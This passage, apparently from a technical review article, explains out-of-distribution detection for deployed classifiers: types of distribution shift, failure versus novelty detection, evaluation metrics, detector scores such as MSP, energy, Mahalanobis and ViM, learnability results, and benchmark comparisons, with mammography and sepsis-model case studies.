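# Telling competent generalisation from failure when deployed models meet out-of-distribution inputs

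## Unfamiliar inputs and the ways a model can respond to them

A machine learning model learns from examples. A developer collects training data, such as photographs of meals labelled with the name of each dish, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Statisticians treat this data as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which determines how often each kind of input occurs and which answer goes with it. Deployment means using the trained model on inputs that nobody has labelled yet.

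*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the closed-world assumption behind most models, which is that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs for which this holds are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD inputs are common. For example, users upload selfies to a food classifier, and hospitals replace their scanners. Models perform well on some OOD inputs, fail on others, and on others competently pursue the wrong goal. The people who run a model usually have to work out which is happening without knowing the right answer.

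### Types of shift

The training distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and their correct answers y has two parts, either of which can change: p(x), the frequency of each input, and p(y | x), the rule that relates answers to inputs.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians, so a correct answer exists and the model may or may not give it. In semantic shift, the correct label for an input is not among the model's labels. This happens when a food classifier is given a selfie, because it has an output for lasagne but none for a face. Hodge and colleagues also count changes in the meaning of a label as semantic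 shift, while most work on OOD detection reserves the term for new classes.

In concept shift, the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. *Estimated Change in Prevalence of Hypertension in Nepal* describes how the two main American heart associations lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 mm Hg in November 2017, so that a person measuring 135/85 was newly classed as hypertensive. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults* reports an estimate that the change raised US prevalence from 31.9% to 45.6% on the same survey data. A model trained on the older diagnoses would keep giving the old answers. A detector that examines only the inputs can't notice a pure concept shift, because the measurements look normal.

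The point at which an input counts as OOD is partly a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured how accurately a network classified them. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. There is no obvious step at which the images stop being in-distribution.

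### What the model may do

The kind of shift does not determine how a model will respond to it, and sometimes the model still answers correctly. *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms* describes two networks that trace the layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans. Both were trained on a training set of 25,728 images, and both still performed well on scans from a different device, although image intensities differed markedly between the two devices.

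In a capability failure, the model acts incompetently on unfamiliar inputs. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system that scores mammograms from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer, using 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With one cut-off for all machines, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips device, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens and 2 of 20 on the GE. With a cut-off fitted to the Philips device alone, it still missed 8, and this figure may be too low because there were too few cancers to test the cut-off on separate data. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few images from this device, but say that differences in image processing could also be responsible.

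A model can also stay competent but pursue an unintended goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call this goal misgeneralisation. They cite an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes with keys and, once keys outnumbered boxes, kept collecting keys it could not use. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure because the remedies differ. Making a model better at predicting the results of its actions should reduce incompetence, but it can make matters worse if the model is pursuing the wrong goal.

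Finally, some inputs have no valid answer. Any dish the food classifier names for the selfie will be wrong, so the only good response is to decline. Ordinary classifiers often assign such an input to a known class with high confidence instead.

These outcomes can look alike from outside. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan had nurses reporting too many alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it paused the alerts. Their number is consistent with two explanations. The model's performance may have deteriorated because the mix of patients had changed, as *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out. But the alerts may also have been accurate, since more than a quarter of patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

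### Three questions for a detector

A detector is a component that examines an input, or the model's response to it, and determines whether to raise a flag. Detectors can be used to answer quite different questions.

OOD detection determines whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, while failure detection determines whether the model's output is wrong. Only failure detection depends on the model. Guérin and colleagues write f for the model and Ω for the function that gives the true answer, and define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which the two agree, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}. A perfect failure detector flags exactly the inputs outside that scope. Replacing the network changes the scope, and therefore the perfect failure detector, but leaves the perfect OOD detector the same.

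Research has often conflated whether an input comes from another distribution with whether the model gets it wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) distinguish an "outlier label", which marks inputs from another distribution, from a "failure label", which marks wrong predictions. They complain that most papers on OOD detection promise to catch failures but test against the outlier label. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques tuned for OOD detection did less well at detecting failures. Many of these techniques may not even establish where an input comes from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that they instead detect whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction.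 *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines the target in terms of failure. Its detector should accept only inputs the model classifies correctly, rejecting misclassified inputs of known classes and every input from a new class.

We can also ask whether a model's behaviour is what its designers intended. This question adds much more for an agent that acts over many steps than for a classifier, where the correct label already expresses the intention. The key-collecting agent executes each move well, so a detector that looks for clumsiness or low confidence would not detect that its behaviour is unintended. Detecting that requires an independent statement of what the agent was meant to do.

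### The new scanner

Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and a model trained on images from the old one reads the first 1,000 new images, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. A perfect OOD detector flags all 1,000, because none of them comes from the training distribution, and the hospital loses 900 correct readings. A perfect failure detector, which is designed to detect errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, flags only the 100 wrong readings.

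Suppose the old scanner, which is still running, supplies another 1,000 images, and the model reads 950 of them correctly. The perfect OOD detector lets all 1,000 through, including the 50 that the model misreads.

| | Images answered | Errors among the answers | Correct readings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 2,000 | 150 | 0 |
| Perfect OOD detector | 1,000 | 50 | 900 |
| Perfect failure detector | 1,850 | 0 | 0 |

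Both detectors are idealisations. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) restates the known result that error-free OOD detection is impossible in general when the two distributions overlap. Here, overlap would mean that some images could have come from either scanner. But the pattern in the table is realistic. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on standard image collections, using the known origin of each image, and in most of their tests it missed more than 7% of the model's errors.

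A real detector gives each image a suspicion score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. (Jaeger and colleagues use confidence scores instead, so a low value triggers the flag.) A false alarm is a flag on an image that should not have been flagged, and which images should be flagged depends on whether the aim is to detect OOD inputs or failures. When the perfect OOD detector flags the 1,000 new images, it raises no false alarms if the aim is to detect OOD inputs, but 900 if the aim is to detect failures.

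AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positive. For example, a crude score might be 1 for every image from the new scanner and 0 for every image from the old one. Its AUROC is 1 if "positive" means "from the new scanner". If "positive" means "wrongly read", its AUROC is 0.59 over the 2,000 images and 0.5 over the new images alone, since those all tie.

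FPR@95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, here 950 of the old scanner's images, and measures the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. If 200 of the 1,000 new images pass, FPR@95 is 20%. The name means "false positive rate at 95% true positives", which makes sense only if in-distribution inputs count as the positives, the convention Yang and colleagues follow. In everyday terms, the false alarms are the 50 old images that the detector flags. An FPR@95 of 20% doesn't show whether the 200 accepted images include all of the 100 errors on the new scanner's images or none of them.

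Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model may answer. On the new images, the perfect OOD detector reduces coverage to zero, while the perfect failure detector keeps it at 90%. An imperfect detector might flag 200 of these images, including 70 of the 100 errors. Coverage is then 80%, and 30 of the remaining 800 answers are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 3.75%. Jaeger and colleagues propose judging detectors by this error rate averaged over all thresholds, because failure AUROC alone can reward a worse model. Suppose a change in training causes 100 more misreadings, all so obvious that they score above every correct reading. A failure AUROC of 0.80 would rise to about 0.90, even though the hospital would get 800 correct readings instead of 900. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) finds that evaluations still largely treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately.

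Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the model assigns 90% confidence to each of the 1,000 new images, it is perfectly calibrated on them, but its confidence doesn't help find the 100 errors. Conversely, halving every confidence value leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the values no longer match how often the model is right. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat calibration and failure detection as separate tasks.

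A system can likewise keep ranking cases well when its threshold no longer suits the inputs, as a British study of Google's mammography system illustrates. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that the system marked 10.9% of women for recall when the images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, against 6.3% for the older model. They then ran it silently at 12 screening sites, where the AUROC of its cancer score was 0.98, the same as on archived images. But at the two services involved it marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers moved the threshold, and the rates in the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%. The score still separated cancers from healthy breasts, but the original threshold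 had been chosen on images from about 2016 and no longer suited those from 2023. Kelly and colleagues point to new machines as part of the reason, along with changes in how the human readers worked and in how common cancer was among the women screened, so several kinds of shift were probably present at once.

### Missing and late labels

The arithmetic above depends on knowing that 900 readings were right. In deployment, somebody has to check which readings are right, and hospitals often buy the model to avoid that work. Some correct answers also take years to emerge. A missed breast cancer may surface between screenings or at the next one, three years later, so Kelly and colleagues followed the women in their archive for up to 39 months. Two weeks into the live trial, they had no such outcomes, so they reset the threshold using the recall rate. Blum and colleagues still lacked complete two-year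 follow-up when they published in August 2026 on mammograms from 2022 and 2023.

Rare outcomes make the wait longer. The live British trial found 73 cancers at screening among 9,266 cases, and its figures varied so much from week to week that real drift was hard to detect. The model's decisions can also affect which labels arrive. Where clinicians act on its output, a woman they recall gets a biopsy if she needs one, but a woman they send home isn't tested again until she develops symptoms or has her next screening, so false alarms are discovered long before missed cancers. A substitute measure such as the recall rate is available immediately, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the sepsis alerts, because it rises both when the model deteriorates and when more of the patients are ill.

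## How detectors score a single input as unfamiliar

Without labels, a detector has to work from the input, the model's internal response to it, and whatever the developer kept from training. It reduces these to a single number. Most of the methods below are post-hoc, meaning a developer can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

### From an image to a flag

A neural network that classifies images works in stages. Its earlier layers convert the pixels of an image x into a list of numbers, the features z(x), typically hundreds or thousands of them. The last layer then computes one logit for each known class, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits l₁, l₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to one:

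pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

A detector computes its score from the model's features, logits or probabilities. Depending on the score, either a high or a low value marks the input as unfamiliar.

Developers can set the threshold without any OOD images, for example by letting 95% of familiar images pass, as in FPR@95. But the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose a detector with this threshold catches 80% of OOD images. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, it flags 80 of those and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct. If half the images are OOD, 94% are correct. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) treats the proportion of OOD images as unknown, as it usually is in deployment.

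### Scores from the logits

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), maxᵢ pᵢ, as a baseline. The detector flags inputs with a low MSP, on the assumption that a classifier should spread its probability over several classes when an image clearly belongs to none of them. But MSP measures only whether the model is unsure which known class to choose.

MSP also discards part of the information in the logits. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image logits of (4, 1, 0) and another (10, 7, 6). The exponentials of the first set are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top class gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 0.936. The second set is the first with 6 added to every logit, which multiplies each exponential by e⁶. This factor cancels in the softmax, so the top class for the second image also gets 0.936.

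The maximum logit, a score from 2019, separates the two images, because it is 4 for one and 10 for the other. So does the energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues applied to OOD detection in 2020:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ/T)

T is a temperature, usually set to 1. The log-sum-exp is then 4.07 for the first image and 10.07 for the second, so their energies are −4.07 and −10.07. The first image has the higher energy and is therefore more suspicious. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes OOD inputs as having lower free energy, but that ordering fits the log-sum-exp without its minus sign. MSP is related to the maximum logit and energy, since its logarithm equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. This difference is −0.07 for both images because the subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which is what distinguishes the two images.

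Energy is useful if unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller logits, and there is some reason to expect this. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) reports that images from new classes generally have features of smaller overall size, which tend to produce smaller logits. But it adds that images altered to fool a classifier may have abnormally large features. Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar images get smaller logits, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every logit rises by the same amount.

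Several later methods alter the network's response before scoring it. ReAct (2021) clips unusually large activations, while ASH (2023) removes some activations and rescales the rest. The older ODIN (2017) divides the logits by a temperature and slightly perturbs the image. Someone must choose the settings for such methods. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used ODIN's default temperature of 1,000 and perturbation of 0.0014, but warned that these values came from tuning on images of new classes.

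### Distances between features

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced a score based on Mahalanobis distance in 2018. To use it, a developer runs the training images through the network and calculates the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class, along with a covariance matrix C that all classes share. C records how widely the features vary around their class means, and how they vary together. The squared distance from an image to class i is

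dᵢ(x) = (z(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z(x) − μᵢ)

and the score is the smallest of these distances, minᵢ dᵢ(x).

The matrix C⁻¹ scales each deviation by the normal spread in its direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1. An image that differs from the nearest class mean by 3 in the first feature has a squared distance of 9/9 = 1, which is unremarkable. The same difference in the second feature gives a squared distance of 9/1 = 9, because the image lies three standard deviations from the mean.

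Researchers have refined this score in several ways. Relative Mahalanobis (2021) subtracts the image's distance from the training set as a whole, which reduces the influence of features that don't help to separate the classes. Mahalanobis++ (2025) first scales every feature vector to length one. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, also use the spread of an image's distances to all the classes. A familiar image should be close to one class and far from most others, so its distances should vary widely. Their VarRatio score is

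log minᵢ dᵢ(x) − log Varᵢ dᵢ(x)

An earlier method subtracted α times the variance from the smallest distance, but the right α changed with the scale of the features. VarRatio has no such constant, and it improved on Mahalanobis++ for 16 of the 17 networks that Lee and Kang tested.

Mahalanobis scores summarise each class by its mean and a covariance shared across classes, which suits classes that form roughly elliptical clouds. The nearest-neighbour score, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, does not assume this shape. It scales each image's features to length one, then measures the distance from a new image's features to the k-th closest entry in a stored bank of training features. With k = 1, a single odd training image can make a strange input look familiar. With a larger k, an input looks familiar only if several training images are nearby.

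All these distances depend on the features the network has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that a network trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn the features that distinguish a dog from both.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines features with logits. The developer finds the directions in which the training features vary most. A new image's features then split into a part that lies along these directions and a residual r(x) that does not. A familiar image should leave only a small residual. ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α, treats the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class, and uses the softmax probability of that class as the score:

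s(x) = exp(α‖r(x)‖) / [Σᵢ exp(lᵢ) + exp(α‖r(x)‖)]

The constant α is the average maximum logit of training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the imaginary logit on the same scale as the real ones. Suppose the imaginary logit is 6 for both images in the earlier example. The score is then 403/(58 + 403) = 0.87 for the image with logits (4, 1, 0) and 0.02 for the one with logits (10, 7, 6). ViM ranks images in the same order as α‖r(x)‖ + E(x), so it in effect adds a feature distance to the energy.

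### Disagreement between models

Training could have produced many other networks that fit the data about as well. Bayesian methods represent these possibilities with a probability distribution over the network's parameters. Deep ensembles, from a 2017 paper by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, approximate that distribution by training several networks from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it uses only one network, running it repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off each time.

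Given several sets of probabilities, we can separate two sources of uncertainty. Entropy, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits as follows:

H(average p) = average H(p) + I

The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The remainder I, the mutual information between label and parameters, is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which parameters are right. With two networks and two classes, if both networks output (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is 0.693 and none of it is epistemic. If one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average prediction is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total entropy is still 0.693. But each network's entropy is now 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 is epistemic and comes from their disagreement.

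Valdenegro-Toro argues that epistemic uncertainty should be the leading method for OOD detection, because it measures what the model has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that this uncertainty is still about which known label is correct. With unlimited familiar data, the parameters would become certain and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, yet OOD inputs would still exist. In the paper's example, a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at OOD detection as the training set grew, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary model. The objection is strongest when the data determine all of the parameters. In a flexible network, familiar data may not determine how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, so ensemble members could keep disagreeing about them.

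### Training with examples of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2018. It trains the classifier on familiar images with their labels and also on a collection of OOD images, using the loss

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over familiar images + α × average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

CE is cross-entropy. For a single label y, it is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct class. For outliers, the target u gives every class equal probability, so the cross-entropy is the average of −log pᵢ over the classes. The weight α sets how much the outliers count. An outlier with the probabilities (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) from the earlier example has a cross-entropy of 2.40. Equal probabilities reduce this to 1.10, the minimum for three classes. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence on outliers, so a score such as MSP can detect them.

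The main risk of outlier exposure is that the model becomes unsure about more than the intended inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it reduced accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images, which the model should still have classified correctly.

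Another option is to give the classifier an extra output class for "other". This removes the need to infer unfamiliarity from uncertainty about known classes, but the developer must supply examples of "other". The same paper describes a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

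Lee and Kang measured how well this sort of knowledge transfers by fitting detectors to the features of existing classifiers, using familiar images and outliers. For each outlier collection, they compared a detector fitted on other images from that collection with one fitted only on different collections. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the AUROC of a linear detector fell from 0.989 to 0.917 when the test collection was excluded from fitting. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747. VarRatio, which uses no outliers, reached 0.891 and 0.808. On collections excluded from fitting, using outliers therefore helped slightly on ImageNet and did harm on CIFAR-100, because the detector had largely learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation collection did not cause this problem.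 Valdenegro-Toro recommends training on OOD data only when the developer knows which OOD inputs to expect.

### Why low density is not enough

A density model uses the training data to estimate p(x), the probability density of familiar inputs, and flags an input when −log p(x) is high. This looks like a more direct test of familiarity, since it doesn't depend on a classifier's choice between labels. But the probability that x is OOD also depends on the density q(x) of OOD inputs and on their share π of all inputs. By Bayes' rule,

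P(OOD | x) = πq(x) / [(1 − π)p(x) + πq(x)]

For a given π, this probability increases with the ratio q(x)/p(x), and knowing p(x) alone does not fix that ratio.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally far from 0, so both have a familiar density of 0.054, and a density model gives them the same score. But the ratio of OOD density to familiar density at x is exp(2x − 2), which is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. If half of all inputs are OOD, the probability of being OOD is 0.2% at −2 and 88% at 2.

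A perfect density model of the familiar inputs ranks values by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking by the ratio, which here is the same as ranking by x, gives 0.921. A worse density model can be a better detector. If the model wrongly places the mean at −1, the AUROC rises to 0.919, and it approaches 0.921 as the assumed mean moves towards minus infinity. This also happens with real features. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a density model with one Gaussian cloud per class. In the paper's experiments, replacing the model's estimated covariance step by step with a generic one made it fit familiar ImageNet features less well but detect OOD images better.

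Ranking by low density would be correct if q(x) were constant, meaning that OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs. But whether inputs are evenly spread depends on how we record them. Suppose familiar values are uniform between 0 and 1, so the density is the same at 0.1 and 0.9. If we record the square of each value instead, these two points become 0.01 and 0.81, where the density is 5 and 0.56. The ratio q(x)/p(x) does not change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor.

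In 2019 Jie Ren and colleagues proposed training a second density model on background statistics, such as those common to images in general, and scoring inputs by log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p is the original model's density and p₀ is the background model's. A low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar, but the developer has to decide what counts as background.

Another proposal scores an input by how typical it is, which can differ from how high its density is. In a standard normal distribution with 10,000 dimensions, the origin has the highest density, but almost every sample lies about 100 units away from it. A test based on distance from the origin would therefore flag the origin as atypical, but a test based on the average coordinate would not, because that average is close to 0 for ordinary samples too. The developer has to choose which statistic to test, and also how much detail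 the model should capture. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model that distinguishes breeds would assign a typical dog a hundredth of the density of a typical cat, and that difference doesn't help detect animals that are neither.

The families of scores differ in what they require from the developer:

| Family | What it needs besides the classifier | What it measures |
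|---|---|---|
| MSP | Nothing | Is the model unsure which known class applies? |
| Maximum logit, energy | Access to the logits | Are the logits weak overall? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Training features and class labels | Are the features far from every class mean? |
| Nearest neighbours | A stored bank of training features | Are there few training examples nearby? |
| ViM | Training features and logits | Do the features leave the usual directions while the logits stay weak? |
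| Ensembles, Bayesian methods | Usually extra training or repeated runs | Do plausible models disagree about the label? |
| Outlier exposure | Outlier examples and retraining | Is the model unsure, as it learned to be on outliers? |
| Added "other" class | Outlier examples and retraining | Does the input resemble the outliers used in training? |
| Density model | Training data and usually a separate model | Is the input rare among familiar inputs? |

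### When familiar data are enough

Learning theorists study what assumptions would allow a method to detect OOD inputs from familiar data alone. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, the learner knows which pairs of familiar and OOD distributions are possible but not which pair it faces. It receives samples only from the familiar distribution. Its risk is (1 − π) times the rate at which it rejects familiar inputs, plus π times the rate at which it accepts OOD inputs.

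OOD detection is learnable if, for every possible pair, the learner can come within any chosen margin ε of the lowest achievable risk with probability at least 1 − δ. It is uniformly learnable if a single sample size, determined by ε and δ, is enough for every pair. If the required sample size is finite for each pair but has no upper limit across pairs, OOD detection is only non-uniformly learnable, and nobody can fix the number of samples in advance.

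| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and OOD regions don't overlap | No | No |
| A distance greater than a known τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has bounded size |
| They don't overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has bounded size |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
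| As in the previous row, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has bounded size |

Non-overlap is not enough because a finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and without further assumptions a gap could belong to either region. This result disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper that formalised the problem. In ordinary classification, learning is possible if the candidate rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, but OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when the corresponding dimension is 1.

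A known separation τ solves the problem of gaps, because every input within τ of a training example must be familiar. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 can accept those inputs and reject all others. If τ is 1 and the training examples are at 0 and 5 on a line, it accepts values from −1 to 1 and from 4 to 6. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as more examples arrive. There is no general limit on the number of examples it needs, because familiar inputs may lie in any number of distant clusters. If they all lie within a region of known size, finitely many neighbourhoods cover it, so such a limit exists and learning is uniform.

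The paper suggests that such separation may exist in the features of a suitably trained network, which could help explain why detectors often work in practice. But a developer who has no OOD examples can't check whether the separation exists.

### How the methods now compare

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. Their OOD images were 655 mislabelled photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show nothing from any of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so detectors have less opportunity to exploit differences between sources.

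The table gives each detector's FPR@95 for three of the classifiers. FPR@95 here is the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepted. EVA-02 and DINOv3 are larger and newer than ResNet-50.

| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.0 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Energy | 88.9 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
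| Nearest neighbours | 91.5 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| ViM | 87.0 | 68.2 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 86.4 | 87.2 | 94.2 |

Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest FPR@95 for six of the eight classifiers, but even the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. The ranking of detectors can also change with the metric. On EVA-02, energy had a better FPR@95 than MSP but a worse AUROC (0.689 against 0.744).

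Other test collections are much easier. With EVA-02, the best of the 21 detectors accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of NINCO, a collection that its makers checked for stray ImageNet objects. These figures make the methods look better than they are, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results.

Detector rankings also depend on how the classifier was trained. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and found no method that was always best. Average detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Some training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, compress the features and narrow the range of the logits. This hurt scores based on the model's output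 more than scores based on the geometry of the features.

How well a detector works also depends on the kind of shift. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested detectors on new classes, deliberately altered images, synthetic images, corrupted images and images with several known objects. With a vision transformer, ViM had an AUROC of 0.958 on new classes but 0.569 on altered images. A Mahalanobis score averaged over all the network's layers had an AUROC of 0.956 on corrupted images but 0.261 on images with several known objects. The second figure is well below chance, which means the detector usually scored those images as more familiar than ordinary ones.

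Rozumnyi and colleagues got their lowest error rates from vision-language models, which represent images and phrases in a shared feature space and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. A method called NegLabel adds names of things outside the known classes, and flags an image if the known names account for too little of its total similarity to all the names. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to generate 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, such as similar breeds or instruments. With these names, the best model accepted 51.3% of the OOD images. When they supplied the true names of the objects in the OOD images, the same model accepted only 6.0%. This shows that the model's features could separate most of the OOD images from the known classes, but the detector needed the names of the objects that might appear.

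## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong answer

Researchers usually test detectors on how well they separate known classes from new ones, but the people who run a model mostly want to stop its wrong answers. By 2023 several groups, including Jaeger et al. and Guérin et al., had found that newer detectors were no better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) at catching errors. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) investigated what those detectors were responding to.

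### A test set with new classes and little else

Many test collections differ from ImageNet in style as well as in their classes. A detector can therefore do well on a set of plant photographs or close-ups of textures by reacting to style alone. Other collections include known classes by mistake. One treats "pastry dough" as new, although "dough" is among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky drew their new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection of about 21,000 classes that contains the standard 1,000. Both were built by the same procedure, so their images differ little in style. They left out any class broader or narrower than a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also left out all living things, because the collection's hierarchy arranges these inconsistently, and any class that a model might reasonably group with a known one. For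 example, a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new. Finally, they spent 20 hours comparing images by eye to remove lookalikes such as violas and violins. The resulting test set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and calculated two kinds of AUROC. For new-class detection, a detector should pass every ImageNet image and flag every image of a new class. For failure detection, it should also flag the ImageNet images that the network misclassifies. The table gives averages over the networks. It includes results for OpenImage-O, an earlier hand-picked collection of new classes from a different source. Maximum cosine is a version of the maximum logit that ignores the overall size of the features.

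| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.550 |

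On OpenImage-O, ViM and ASH were clearly better than MSP, but on ImageNet-OOD no detector beat MSP by as much as 0.01. Among the images on which the methods disagreed most, ViM tended to flag those that resemble textures, and ASH those that resemble text. This may explain the difference, since these tendencies help when the new classes also look different from the old ones.

For failures, MSP was ahead of every other score, with 0.869 against 0.825 for ViM. The maximum logit is a puzzling case, because it beat MSP slightly on new classes but lost on failures, even though a detector should flag new classes in both tests. The explanation lies in the familiar images that the network gets wrong. If a is the network's accuracy on familiar images, then

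AUROC for new classes = a × AUROC(correct against new) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified against new)

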